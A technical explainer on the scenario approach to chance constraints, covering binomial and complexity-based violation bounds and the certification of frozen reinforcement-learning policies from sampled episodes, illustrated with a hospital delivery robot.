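# The scenario approach to chance constraints, and how its violation bounds grow with episode length in reinforcement learning

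## Chance constraints, sampled scenarios and episodes

The scenario approach is a method for making a decision under uncertainty and bounding the probability that the decision will fail. The user draws random samples of the uncertain situation, looks for a decision that satisfies a constraint in all or nearly all of them, and then computes an upper bound on the probability that the decision breaks the constraint in a new situation. Control engineers developed the theory in the 2000s. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards how to act over many steps, have since used it to certify learned behaviour. In that setting the bound tends to grow with the number of steps, and once it reaches 1 it is vacuous, since every probability is at most 1.

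A delivery robot in a hospital must reach a goal within T steps without touching a hazard, such as a person, a trolley or a wet patch of floor. Nobody knows the probability distribution of what the robot will meet on its way, but the hospital can let it drive, or simulate it, and record what happens. Any contact with a hazard is a violation. If the robot runs out of time without touching a hazard, the delivery has failed but the run was safe.

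### The chance constraint

A rule that the robot must never touch anything is hard to honour, because somebody can always step out of a doorway. A chance constraint is weaker: the requirement must hold with at least a stated probability, say in 99 runs out of 100. Let x stand for the decision (the robot's route, for example), let δ stand for everything uncertain, and let f(x, δ) ≤ 0 mean that decision x is safe in situation δ. The chance constraint is then

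P{ f(x, δ) > 0 } ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk that the user accepts. The probability on the left is the violation probability of x, which Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, write as V(x).

Finding the best x under such a constraint is difficult even when the distribution of δ is known. Checking a single candidate requires integrating over all the uncertain quantities at once. Geng and Xie (2019) point out in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review for power-system engineers, that this integration is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm. Simulation can replace the integral, but an accurate estimate may take a very large number of runs.

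The set of acceptable decisions also tends to be non-convex, which makes optimisation harder. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. A chance constraint can produce a non-convex set even when the decisions allowed in each situation form a convex one. Suppose the robot must choose a lane through a lobby ten metres wide, and three kinds of day are equally likely. The whole width is free on the first kind, only the two metres along the left wall on the second, and only the two metres along the right wall on the third. If the hospital accepts a violation on one day in three, the robot may drive along either wall. But halfway between these two lanes, it would hit something on two days in three. A solver that improves its answer by small moves can get stuck on one side of the gap.

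The distribution is also a difficulty. Geng and Xie remark that distributions are models which "exist only in our imagination", whereas data exist in reality. The one case they describe as easy to solve has a single linear constraint, Gaussian uncertainty and ε of at most one half, conditions that a hospital corridor does not meet.

An older approach in engineering avoids probabilities and requires the constraint to hold in the worst case, for every possible δ. The acceptable set stays convex if each individual constraint is convex, but there are usually infinitely many constraints to satisfy, and efficient methods exist only when f depends on δ in simple ways. Guarding against the worst case can also make the solution much worse. Calafiore and Campi give a deliberately extreme example with one variable x that the user wants as small as possible. In all but a millionth of situations x need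 only be at least 0, and in the remaining millionth it must be at least 1,000,000. The worst-case answer is 1,000,000, but a user who accepts a risk slightly above one in a million can choose 0. Similarly, the robot's worst case includes a person who walks straight into its path, and the only plan that satisfies the constraint then is to stay parked. However, a chance constraint puts no limit on how bad the tolerated violations are.

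### The scenario program

A scenario is one independent random sample of the uncertainty. The scenario program replaces the full constraint with N sampled ones and finds the best x that satisfies f(x, δ(i)) ≤ 0 for all N scenarios δ(1), …, δ(N). If f is convex in x, this is an ordinary convex problem with finitely many constraints, which standard software can solve. Its solution performs at least as well as the worst-case solution because it has fewer constraints.

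What counts as one scenario depends on the problem. *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, a tutorial by Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), describes one design in which a scenario is a set of four physical parameters and another in which it is a complete sequence of disturbances over a fixed number of time steps. For the robot, a scenario can be everything that happens from when it leaves the store room until it arrives at the ward.

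The user does not need to know the distribution P, because the guarantee holds whatever P is. But Calafiore and Campi stress that the same P both generates the samples and defines the violation probability. If the hospital samples at night and the robot then works during visiting hours, the guarantee applies only to nights. The samples must also be independent. Five hundred consecutive moments of one drive share the same corridor and passers-by, so they do not count as five hundred scenarios.

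### Two levels of probability

Because the samples are random, the solution and its violation probability are random too. A guarantee therefore consists of a bound ε on the violation probability and a confidence 1 − β that the bound holds. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti consider the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 points drawn independently from an unknown distribution in the plane. The scenario program has three decision variables, which are the strip's slope, height and half-width. They prove that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵, the strip contains at least 99 per cent of the distribution, so ε is 0.01 and β is 10⁻⁵.

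If 100,000 analysts each draw their own 1,650 points and fit their own strip, on average one of them will get a strip that misses more than 1 per cent of the distribution. For each of the others, the next point has at most a 1 per cent chance of falling outside the strip. So ε applies to the next scenario, and β to the sample already drawn. The unlucky analyst cannot detect the problem from those 1,650 points alone. Campi, Garatti and Prandini mention the crudest case, in which every draw gives the same scenario.

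Reducing β takes far fewer extra scenarios than reducing ε. The necessary N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β, so a user can make β negligible with a modest increase in N. In the tutorial's own example, also with three variables and ε = 0.01, 5,206 scenarios bring β down to 10⁻¹⁰, even with a simplified formula that overestimates the number needed. By contrast, for ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti compute that reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the number of scenarios from 2,942 to 29,513.

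Early theory could not justify sample sizes this small. The usual starting point for chance constraints is Abraham Charnes and William Cooper's 1959 work on linear programs, although Geng and Xie trace the first chance-constrained program to a paper by Charnes and co-authors a year earlier. For decades, most methods relied on particular families of distributions. Calafiore and Campi's 2005 paper gave a guarantee for every convex problem and every distribution, but the number of samples grew in proportion to 1/β, and the strip would have needed about 30 million points. *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (Calafiore and Campi, 2006) applied the method to control problems that are intractable in their worst-case form, and gave a more efficient bound. For the strip with its 1,650 points, even that bound gives a confidence of −47.4, which is meaningless. Campi and Garatti's 2008 bound,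 the tail of a binomial distribution, is exact for a whole class of convex problems, including the strip, so no better bound can hold for all convex problems.

### Policies and episodes

The robot acts repeatedly, seeing the result of each action before the next, instead of choosing x once. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state (for the robot, its position, its speed and the things around it), an action is taken, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy gives the probability of each possible action in each state. An episode is one run from start to end, and the horizon T is the maximum number of decision steps in an episode.

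Chance enters an episode through the starting state, the policy's random choices and the environment's response. If all three follow fixed distributions, episodes are independent samples from one distribution, and a whole episode can serve as a scenario. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses episodes this way by running a policy N times, recording which episodes were safe, and bounding the probability that the next one is unsafe. Changing the policy changes the distribution of episodes, so the old bound no longer applies directly.

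The per-step violation probability is the probability that the robot touches a hazard at a given step. The episode violation probability is the probability that it does so at least once before the episode ends. Optimisation theorists call a limit on the episode violation probability a joint chance constraint, because a single probability covers the requirements of every step.

### Expected cost and the probability of a violation

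Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning instead assigns a cost to each step, for example 1 whenever the robot is in contact with a hazard, and requires the expected total cost of an episode to stay within a budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this constraint and the whole-episode probability constraint as two common notions of safety. A policy can satisfy the first and badly violate the second. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) imagine a policy with a budget of 25 that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within budget, but one episode in ten costs four times the budget.

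Tetteh and Fleming also measured how standard algorithms behave on three simulated navigation tasks with up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. In all nine reported combinations of algorithm and task, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes, so their figures partly reflect training that failed to meet its own constraint. In the ninth, constrained policy optimisation (CPO) had a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. This result comes from only three training runs of a policy that barely performed the task, so it shows that a policy can meet the budget on average and far exceed it in its worst episodes, but not how common this is.

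Expected cost remains popular because it is easier to handle. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so only the average frequency of each state and action matters. Lu and Yi (2026) note in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* that the problem reduces to a linear program when the transition probabilities are known. The probability that an episode contains a violation also depends on how the bad steps are distributed among episodes. If the robot spends ten steps in contact with hazards over 100 episodes, the expected cost is 0.1 however those steps are distributed. But 1 per cent of episodes contain a violation if all ten steps fall in one episode, and 10 per cent do if they fall in ten different ones.

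A sufficiently strict cost limit does imply the probability limit. Every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so if the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most ε, the probability of a violation in an episode is also at most ε. Chen and Paternain (2024) use this approach in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* and note that it excludes some policies that are safe enough. For example, a robot that touches a hazard for ten steps in one episode out of 200 has an expected count of 0.05, so it fails a limit of 0.01 even though only 0.5 per cent of its episodes contain a violation. Training directly on the probability avoids excluding such policies, but the learning signal then depends on the whole episode and becomes very noisy when the horizon is long.

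The phrase "safe with high probability" may refer to β alone. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the high-probability theorem covers the randomness of the learning process. It guarantees, with the stated confidence, that every policy the algorithm selects meets its limit on expected cost. The paper notes that a single episode may still exceed that limit.

### Why the bound grows with the horizon

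The hospital wants an upper bound on the episode violation probability, and this bound can grow with T for four reasons. First, the risk itself accumulates, because a robot that drives for longer has more chances to touch something. Second, adding up a bound for each step gives a total that rises with every step, even where the same few bad episodes account for the risk at many of them. Third, a plan that fixes more steps in advance has more decision variables, which weakens the bound that a given number of scenarios can support. Fourth, a robot whose policy differs from the one used to generate the sampled episodes may depart from that policy a little at every step, and these departures multiply in the bound of Cloete and colleagues.

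## Computing a violation bound from scenarios

Before considering the horizon, the hospital needs a bound for a single scenario program. Suppose it divides the robot's route into 50 sections, wants a speed limit for each, and has logs of 1,000 independent drives. For every section of every drive, the logs record the highest speed at which the robot could still have stopped in time, given the people and objects in the corridor. The scenario program maximizes the sum of the 50 limits while keeping each limit at or below every value logged for its section, so each limit equals the lowest of those values. A new drive violates the solution if, in at least one section, the robot would have had to drive below the limit to stop in time.

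### The binomial bound

The binomial bound of Campi and Garatti requires only the number of scenarios N, the number of decision variables d and the confidence parameter β. Their theorem has three assumptions. The scenarios are independent draws from one distribution. The objective and the set of decisions that each scenario allows are convex. Every sample of scenarios leaves a feasible region with some interior and exactly one best decision in it. If x* is that best decision, then

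P{ V(x*) > ε } ≤ Σ (i = 0 to d−1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

The probability on the left is over the random draw of the N scenarios, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The sum on the right is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. To get a guarantee, the user sets this sum equal to β and solves for ε numerically. For 1,000 drives, 50 limits and β = 10⁻⁵, ε is 8.4 per cent.

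The uniqueness assumption is easy to meet. If several decisions are optimal, a fixed rule can choose among them, such as taking the one with the smallest norm, and the theorem holds unchanged. The convexity assumption is more restrictive, and nonconvex programs need the different bounds described later.

### Support constraints and the proof

The bound depends on d because at most d scenarios determine the solution. A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal would change the solution, and a convex program with d variables never has more than d of them. With two variables, the solution is like a ball resting at the lowest point between two walls, and removing any other wall would not move it. In the speed-limit program, each limit depends only on the drive with the lowest logged value, so at most 50 drives determine all 50 limits.

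A support constraint always holds with equality at the solution, but *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) points out that a constraint can hold with equality without being a support constraint. If two walls already hold the ball in place, a third wall that touches it is not a support constraint.

The proof starts with programs that have exactly d support constraints in practically every sample, which Campi and Garatti call fully supported. Take any d scenarios, solve the program with these alone, and let v be the violation probability of that solution. In a larger sample of m scenarios, these d are the support constraints exactly when the solution satisfies all the other m − d, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(m−d). Some group of d scenarios must be the supporting one. There are C(m, d) groups, all equally likely, so

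C(m, d) · E[(1 − v)^(m−d)] = 1 for every m ≥ d.

These equations determine every moment of v, and the only distribution that satisfies them is the one where the probability that v is at most a equals a^d, regardless of the program or the distribution of scenarios. With N scenarios, the probability that the solution has a violation probability above ε is then C(N, d) times the integral of (1 − v)^(N−d) · d · v^(d−1) from ε to 1. Repeated integration by parts turns this into the binomial sum. So for fully supported programs the theorem holds with equality, and the average violation probability is d/(N + 1).

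Other programs sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. For these, Campi and Garatti surround the solution with a ball and enlarge the ball until it touches d constraints. The ball meets a new constraint at least as often as its centre violates one, so the binomial sum remains an upper bound. The smallest disk around points in the plane, unlike the narrowest strip, is not fully supported. Both problems have three variables, but two distant points alone can determine the disk, which is then safer than the bound indicates.

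If the user can prove in advance that the number of support constraints never exceeds some s smaller than d, s can replace d in the sum. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) uses this replacement when the uncertain constraint leaves some directions of the decision space unrestricted. The preprint *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (Calafiore, 2026) extends it to decision rules outside convex optimisation that have two properties. First, a decision made from part of the data must accept all the remaining scenarios exactly when that part contains every scenario that determines the decision made from all the data. Second, deleting accepted scenarios outside this determining set must leave the set unchanged.

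### How many scenarios to draw

Often the user fixes ε and β first and asks for N. The binomial sum has no closed-form solution for N, but Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derived a simple sufficient condition:

N ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/β) + d − 1).

Here e is Euler's number, and the factor e/(e − 1) is about 1.58. It comes from bounding the probability of at most m heads by a^m (1 − ε + ε/a)^N, which holds for any a ≥ 1, and then setting a = e and m = d − 1. The table below gives the resulting N.

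| Decision variables d | ε = 0.1, β = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻⁵ | ε = 0.01, β = 10⁻¹⁰ | ε = 0.001, β = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 214 | 2,138 | 3,960 | 21,378 |
| 10 | 325 | 3,246 | 5,067 | 32,451 |
| 100 | 1,749 | 17,483 | 19,305 | 174,829 |

At ε = 0.01, dividing β by 100,000 requires about 1,820 more scenarios for any d. Each additional decision variable adds about 158, which matters for plans whose number of variables grows with the horizon. Dividing ε by ten multiplies both increases, and the total number of scenarios, by ten.

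The formula gives somewhat more scenarios than necessary. For ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵, it gives 10 to 14 per cent more than Campi and Garatti's numerical solutions. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026), for example, still uses an older version with the factor 2. That version requires (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) scenarios, which is 4,303 for ten variables at ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. Where scenarios are hard to obtain, it is better to solve the binomial equation itself.

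### Discarding scenarios

One unusual drive can make the solution too conservative. If a fire drill filled a corridor on one of the 1,000 days, the speed limit for that section drops permanently to walking pace. In sampling and discarding, the user removes r of the N scenarios after looking at them and solves the program with the rest. This improves the solution but weakens the guarantee.

The cost in ε follows from the binomial theorem. Fix which r scenarios to remove, and require that the final solution violates all of them. If its violation probability is v, this happens with probability v^r. Adding up over all C(N, r) possible choices covers every rule the user might follow, including the one that gives the best objective value. The result is

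β = C(r + d − 1, r) · Σ (i = 0 to r+d−1) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Removing r scenarios affects the bound like adding r decision variables, and a coefficient loosens the bound further to account for the choice of which scenarios to remove. The calculation assumes that r is fixed before the data are collected. If the user instead keeps removing scenarios until the result looks good, the confidence parameter β must cover every value of r they could have chosen.

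The coefficient can be large, and for a long time nobody had a tight bound for programs with several variables. Romao, Papachristodoulou and Margellos (2020), in *On the exact feasibility of convex scenario programs with discarded constraints*, eliminated the coefficient for one order of removal. The user solves the program, drops d scenarios that include all the current support constraints, solves again, and repeats. The binomial sum up to r + d − 1 is then a valid bound without the coefficient, and it is exact for some programs.

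With ten speed limits, 5,000 drives and β = 10⁻⁵, the explicit formula of Alamo and colleagues, with d − 1 replaced by r + d − 1, gives ε = 0.65 per cent without removals. After 20 removals in two stages of ten, ε is 1.28 per cent. If the user picks the 20 freely, the coefficient is about ten million and ε rises to 1.79 per cent. With one variable, the coefficient equals 1 and the two bounds coincide. Calafiore shows that the law is then exact: if scores have a continuous distribution and the user discards the r largest, the violation probability averages (r + 1)/(N + 1).

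Calafiore also warns that a removed scenario belongs in the exact count only if it is needed to reconstruct the removals or the final decision. If scenarios are discarded in other ways, the user needs the bound with the coefficient or another conservative bound.

### Using the complexity seen after solving

The binomial bound uses d = 50, the number of variables, even if far fewer drives determine the limits. Suppose a handful of visiting-hour drives were slow nearly everywhere, and only eight different drives set all 50 limits. The complexity of the solution, meaning the number of scenarios that suffice to reproduce it, is then eight. The binomial bound requires d to be fixed before the drives are sampled, so it does not justify the ε = 2.6 per cent that d = 8 would give.

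That step is invalid, because the hospital learned the number eight from the same data. *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization*, a manuscript Garatti and Campi submitted in 2021, gives a counterexample with two variables. Each scenario requires the solution to lie inside a valley, and the program looks for the lowest allowed point. Nine scenarios in ten are V-shaped valleys with their tips spread along a horizontal line, and the tenth is a U-shaped valley lower down. If the sample contains two or more V-shaped valleys, the solution sits where two of their walls cross and has two support constraints. It has a single support constraint only if the sample contains at most one V-shaped valley, and then it violates at least 90 per cent of new scenarios.

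With 20 scenarios and one support constraint, the invalid substitution would give a chance of about one in a million that the violation probability exceeds one half, when in fact it is certain to. The theory still holds because samples of this kind have a probability of only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ here. A valid bound can therefore limit the probability of seeing a low complexity together with a high violation, but it cannot guarantee anything about the violation once a low complexity has been seen, unless the user adds information from outside the data. Garatti and Campi show that a rough prior belief about how the complexity is distributed is enough to draw strong conclusions.

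Calafiore's preprint works out exactly which information is missing. Let p_n(k) be the probability that a sample of n scenarios has complexity k. Under the two properties described above, the probability that the next scenario is satisfied, given complexity k, is

[p_(N+1)(k) / p_N(k)] · (N + 1 − k)/(N + 1).

If the first factor is 1, the average violation probability is k/(N + 1), as in the fully supported case. In the valley example with 20 scenarios and k = 1, the first factor is about 0.105, and the formula correctly gives a 10 per cent chance that the next scenario is satisfied. A user can estimate the first factor by simulating many samples, but this isn't possible for a hospital with only one set of logs.

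Campi and Garatti's wait-and-judge theory of 2018 gave the first valid bound of the joint kind, in which ε is computed after solving the problem, from the number of support constraints. Their 2022 work on risk and complexity added a lower bound on the violation probability. Both relied on non-degeneracy, which essentially means that only one minimal set of scenarios reproduces the solution. Two identical logs break this condition. Removing either one leaves the solution unchanged, so neither is a support constraint, but removing both may change it. Later work dropped the condition for the upper bound by defining the complexity as the size of the smallest set that reproduces the solution.

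Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, a preprint that presents a software toolbox, state the current version. For each complexity k below N, let t be the only number between 0 and 1 that satisfies

(β/N) · Σ (i = k to N−1) C(i, k) t^(i−k) = C(N, k) t^(N−k),

and set ε(k) = 1 − t. For k = N, ε(k) is 1. With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε(k) at the observed k.

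The equation becomes more readable once the series on the left is summed:

C(N, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(N−k) = (β/(Nε)) · Q,

where Q is the probability of more than k heads in N tosses and is practically 1 at the solution. So the user looks for the ε at which exactly k heads would have a probability of about β/(Nε). For the hospital, N = 1,000, k = 8 and β = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 0.0317 both sides are about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is 3.2 per cent. That compares with 8.4 per cent from the 50 variables and 2.6 per cent from the invalid substitution.

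The gain depends on the data. If all 50 limits had come from different drives, ε(50) would have been 9.3 per cent, slightly worse than the bound based on d. In this example, the bound based on the observed complexity is smaller whenever the complexity is 43 or less. A user can take the smaller of the two bounds and keep the confidence at 1 − β by computing each with β/2.

Under non-degeneracy and a consistency condition, a companion formula also gives a lower bound on the violation probability. This bound is zero for eight drives out of 1,000 at this β, so it does not help the hospital decide whether the limits are stricter than necessary.

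Counting complexity also gives a more flexible way to discard scenarios. The program may violate any scenario's constraint, with a penalty added to the objective, and k then counts every violated scenario plus those on the boundary that are needed to reproduce the solution. The user need not choose the number of violated scenarios in advance, because ε(k) gives a bound for every possible value of k.

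How quickly ε(k) approaches the fraction k/N is the subject of Garatti and Campi (2026), *Learning by Compression*, a preprint about learning rules that reconstruct their result from a subset of the data. It quotes an upper limit on ε(k) that needs no equation solving:

ε(k) ≤ k/N + (2√(k+1)/N)(√ln(k+1) + 4) + (2/N)√((k+1) ln(1/β)) + ln(1/β)/N.

For the eight drives this gives 7.3 per cent, which is much looser than the exact 3.2 but still below 8.4. In the existing formula, the worst-case margin above k/N shrinks like √(ln N / N). In the preprint's new theorem, Garatti and Campi prove that a margin of order 1/√N is enough. The error in estimating a fixed event's probability by counting shrinks at the same rate, so designing from the data does not make the estimate converge more slowly. They also prove that the term k/N is unavoidable at any confidence above one half.

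### Programs that are not convex

Many robot decisions, such as choosing between two corridors, are not convex. The theorem with ε(k) still holds if the program has a unique optimal solution and the user finds it. The preprint *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues, 2026) explains that the theorem is hard to use because global optima are difficult to compute and d no longer limits the complexity, which can be as large as N. When the complexity equals N, ε is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Therefore, no N chosen in advance can guarantee a given ε for non-convex programs in general.

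Counting the complexity is harder too. In a convex program, it is usually enough to look at the constraints that hold with equality at the solution. In a non-convex program, other scenarios can matter. For example, if a trolley blocked the left lane of the lobby on one recorded day, the program may choose the right lane, far from the trolley, when it would have chosen the left lane without that day. To find such scenarios, the user may have to remove scenarios one at a time and solve the whole program again after each removal. Any set that reproduces the solution gives a valid bound, because ε(k) never decreases as k grows, though a set larger than necessary may give a looser bound.

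Gallo and colleagues simplify the calculation for constraints of the form g(x) ≤ b(δ), in which the uncertainty only shifts the limits. For each component of b, they find the scenario with the lowest value, and k is the number of different scenarios found. These scenarios define the feasible region, so ε(k) covers every decision in it, optimal or not, and the user can compute it before solving the program. The speed limits have this form. If the robot could drive at only five fixed speeds, the program would no longer be convex, but the eight drives would still give a bound of 3.2 per cent. The bound can be pessimistic, because it counts every new scenario that would shrink the feasible region, even if the chosen decision remains feasible. In a test that scheduled power stations with real Spanish demand data, Gallo and colleagues found that this pessimism was limited and the saving in computation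 substantial.

A second option is to choose from a finite list. Alamo and colleagues show that if the user fixes n candidate designs before sampling and then draws N ≥ (1/ε) ln(n/β) scenarios, then with confidence 1 − β, every candidate that is safe in all N scenarios has a violation probability of at most ε. A list of a million candidates needs only 2,533 scenarios for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵. But a grid over many variables quickly exceeds a million points. For example, ten values for each of the 50 speed limits make 10⁵⁰ candidates.

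The user can also choose a design first and then test it on fresh scenarios. Since those scenarios played no part in the choice, the count for d = 1 applies. Alamo and colleagues do this in a loop, proposing a design by any method, testing it on fresh scenarios, and trying again if it fails. To keep the total error within β, the j-th test needs (1/ε) ln(π²j²/(6β)) scenarios if no violations are allowed. At ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, that is 1,202 for the first test and 1,662 for the tenth, however many variables the design has. If no available design is safe in every situation, every candidate may fail such a strict test, so they recommend allowing a number of violations that grows from one round to the next.

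### Certifying a further property from the same data

After the limits are set, the hospital may want to know how often the robot will arrive late. The program did not include lateness, so neither d nor the eight drives can bound it. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties*, a preprint by Carè, Campi and Garatti (2026), shows how to compute a bound from the existing logs. The user counts the scenarios that reproduce the solution, adds the number of other scenarios in which the solution fails the new requirement, and enters the total into the same function ε(k). If the robot would have been late on 12 logged drives besides those eight, k is 20, and the probability of a late delivery is at most 5.1 per cent with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵.

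The bound also covers the original requirement, because it limits the probability that the robot is late or needed a lower speed somewhere. The new requirement can be non-convex or slow to optimise, since the user only has to check it on each scenario. The user can therefore design with a simplified criterion and certify the real one. If the hospital asks about further properties separately, each one adds another β to the chance that some bound is wrong.

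### Software

Scen-Opt, an open-source toolbox by Wooding and colleagues, automates most of these steps for linear, quadratic and semidefinite programs, three classes of convex problem with efficient solvers. It runs in a web browser or on the user's own machine, and supports both programs that enforce every sampled constraint and programs that penalize violations. It solves the program and reports bounds on the violation probability. The upper bound holds for any solution it computes from independent scenarios. The lower bound also requires non-degeneracy, and the software can look for breaches of this condition only in the sampled scenarios.

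## Certifying a fixed policy from complete episodes

The speed limits were fitted to the logged drives, so the bound had to account for that fitting. If the hospital tests a policy on new episodes after training has finished, the bound needs no such correction. This holds however the developers trained the policy, and whether it is a neural network or a list of rules.

### The procedure

Cloete and colleagues use this test as the first stage of SPoRt, their method for adapting a safe policy to a new task. For the hospital it has six steps.

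1. Freeze the policy. The robot must not learn during the test, and if it picks actions at random, it must use the same probabilities as in service.
2. Fix the horizon T and the property to certify, here that the robot touches no hazard within T steps.
3. Choose the confidence parameter β.
4. Run N new episodes, each with an independent draw of the starting point and the surroundings.
5. Score each episode by its worst margin, which is the smallest distance to a hazard at any step, with contact counting as a negative distance.
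6. Count the k episodes with a negative score and compute ε from N, k and β.

Cloete and colleagues choose β after collecting the episodes, but it is safer to choose it beforehand. If a hospital lowers the confidence until ε looks acceptable, its choice of β depends on the results, and the stated confidence no longer holds.

Cloete and colleagues let the score represent not only collisions but any property written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "always", "until" and "eventually". One example is the reach-avoid property, which requires the robot to reach its goal within T steps without touching anything before it gets there. The calculation uses only the sign of the score, so a contact sensor and a clock are enough to apply it.

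### One decision variable

Let ρᵢ be the score of episode i. The scenario program looks for the largest number r that satisfies r ≤ ρᵢ for all N episodes, and its solution r* is the lowest score. The program has a single decision variable, and each episode allows an interval of values for r. It is therefore convex, however complicated the policy and the building are. With d = 1, only the first term of the binomial sum remains:

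P{ V(r*) > ε } ≤ (1 − ε)^N.

V(r*) is the probability that a new episode scores below r*. If none of the N episodes contained a violation, r* is at least 0. Every unsafe episode then scores below r*, so the probability of an unsafe episode is at most V(r*). Setting β = (1 − ε)^N gives

ε = 1 − β^(1/N).

The same ε also applies to near misses. If the robot stayed at least 12 centimetres from every hazard in all N runs, then with confidence 1 − β it will come closer than 12 centimetres in at most a fraction ε of future runs.

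A direct argument leads to the same formula. If the true violation probability p were above ε, the chance of N safe episodes in a row would be (1 − p)^N, which is less than β.

If k episodes contained a violation, they have the k lowest scores. Discarding them leaves a program whose solution is again at least 0. Campi and Garatti's formula for discarded scenarios, with d = 1 and r = k, has a coefficient of 1, and it becomes

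β = Σ (i = 0 to k) C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

Cloete and colleagues take their result for k violations from that theorem, which assumes that the user fixes the number of discarded scenarios in advance. The hospital learns k only from the test, but an older result covers this case.

### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The bound of Cloete and colleagues is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the upper limit of a confidence interval for an unknown proportion that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. This limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations in N trials would have probability β. Independent episodes of a frozen policy all have the same violation probability p, so the number of violations is binomial, and the probability of k or fewer is the sum above with p in place of ε.

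The bound ε remains valid when k comes from the data. It falls below the true p only if the test produces so few violations that the probability of seeing that many or fewer, under p, is less than β. Such a count occurs with probability at most β, whatever p is.

For a frozen policy, the scenario approach gives the same answer as a formula from the 1930s, so a spreadsheet can compute ε as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k. The scenario approach has an advantage when a decision is fitted to the sample, as the speed limits are, because the violations in the sample then no longer follow a binomial distribution.

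For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the hospital needs ln β / ln(1 − ε) episodes without a violation, which rounds up to 1,375. If one episode contains a violation, ε rises to 0.0121. A test designed to tolerate one violation needs 1,661 episodes for the same guarantee. The hospital has to choose between these designs beforehand. If it starts with 1,375 episodes and adds 286 only after seeing a violation, the policy has two chances to pass, and β must be divided between them.

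With 10,000 episodes and β = 10⁻⁷, the bound depends on k as follows.

| Violations k | Observed rate | Bound ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 per cent |
| 1 | 0.01 per cent | 0.19 per cent |
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 0.38 per cent |
| 50 | 0.5 per cent | 0.97 per cent |

Cloete and colleagues used about this many episodes and this β for their simulated robot, and obtained ε = 0.009, which corresponds to about 45 violations. Much of the difference between the observed rate and the bound comes from the very small β. At β = 0.05, 10,000 episodes without a violation would give a bound of 0.03 per cent.

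### Where the horizon enters

The formula for ε does not include the episode length T. A set of 1,375 deliveries without a violation gives a bound of 1 per cent whether each delivery takes 20 steps or 2,000. Longer episodes affect ε only through the violations they contain.

Suppose the robot has a one in 100,000 chance of touching something at each step, independently of the other steps. In 10,000 episodes of 20 steps, the hospital should expect two violations, and if it observes exactly two, the bound is 0.22 per cent at β = 10⁻⁷. In 10,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, it should expect about 198 violations because each delivery is more likely to involve a contact, and the bound rises to about 2.8 per cent.

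With the reach-avoid property, a longer horizon lowers the risk. An episode that reaches the goal safely within 50 steps also satisfies a limit of 100, while an episode that needs 80 steps satisfies only the longer limit. So k can fall but never rise as T grows.

### Errors that invalidate the certificate

The most common mistake is to certify a policy on the episodes used to choose it. A neural network with many thousands of parameters can adapt to the particular people and trolleys in 1,375 recorded runs, and a clean record on those runs is then weak evidence about the next one. On fresh episodes, the policy may violate the constraint more often than ε allows. Choosing from a list fixed in advance does much less harm, as with the finite list of designs. With 1,000 candidate policies, each gets a thousandth of β, and the number of clean episodes required rises from 1,375 to 2,062.

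*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) describes a training loop for robots that keeps training and verification data separate. An optimiser trains the policy on a set of scenarios. If the policy satisfies every constraint on that set, a separate check tests it on samples from the full distribution of scenarios. If the check fails, the loop adds the failed scenarios to the training set and restarts both the optimiser and the verification. The verification has to restart because those scenarios now influence the policy. Each round also gives a policy another chance to pass by luck, so the rounds have to share β, as in the loop of Alamo and colleagues.

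Extending T after the test is another mistake, because recordings that stop at step 100 contain no information about step 101, when the robot may have a low battery or be stuck in a part of the building it seldom visits. This error shows up as a cluster of violations late in long deliveries. Shortening T is harmless for the collision property, since a collision within 50 steps is also a collision within 100, but not for reach-avoid, where an arrival after step 50 would become a violation.

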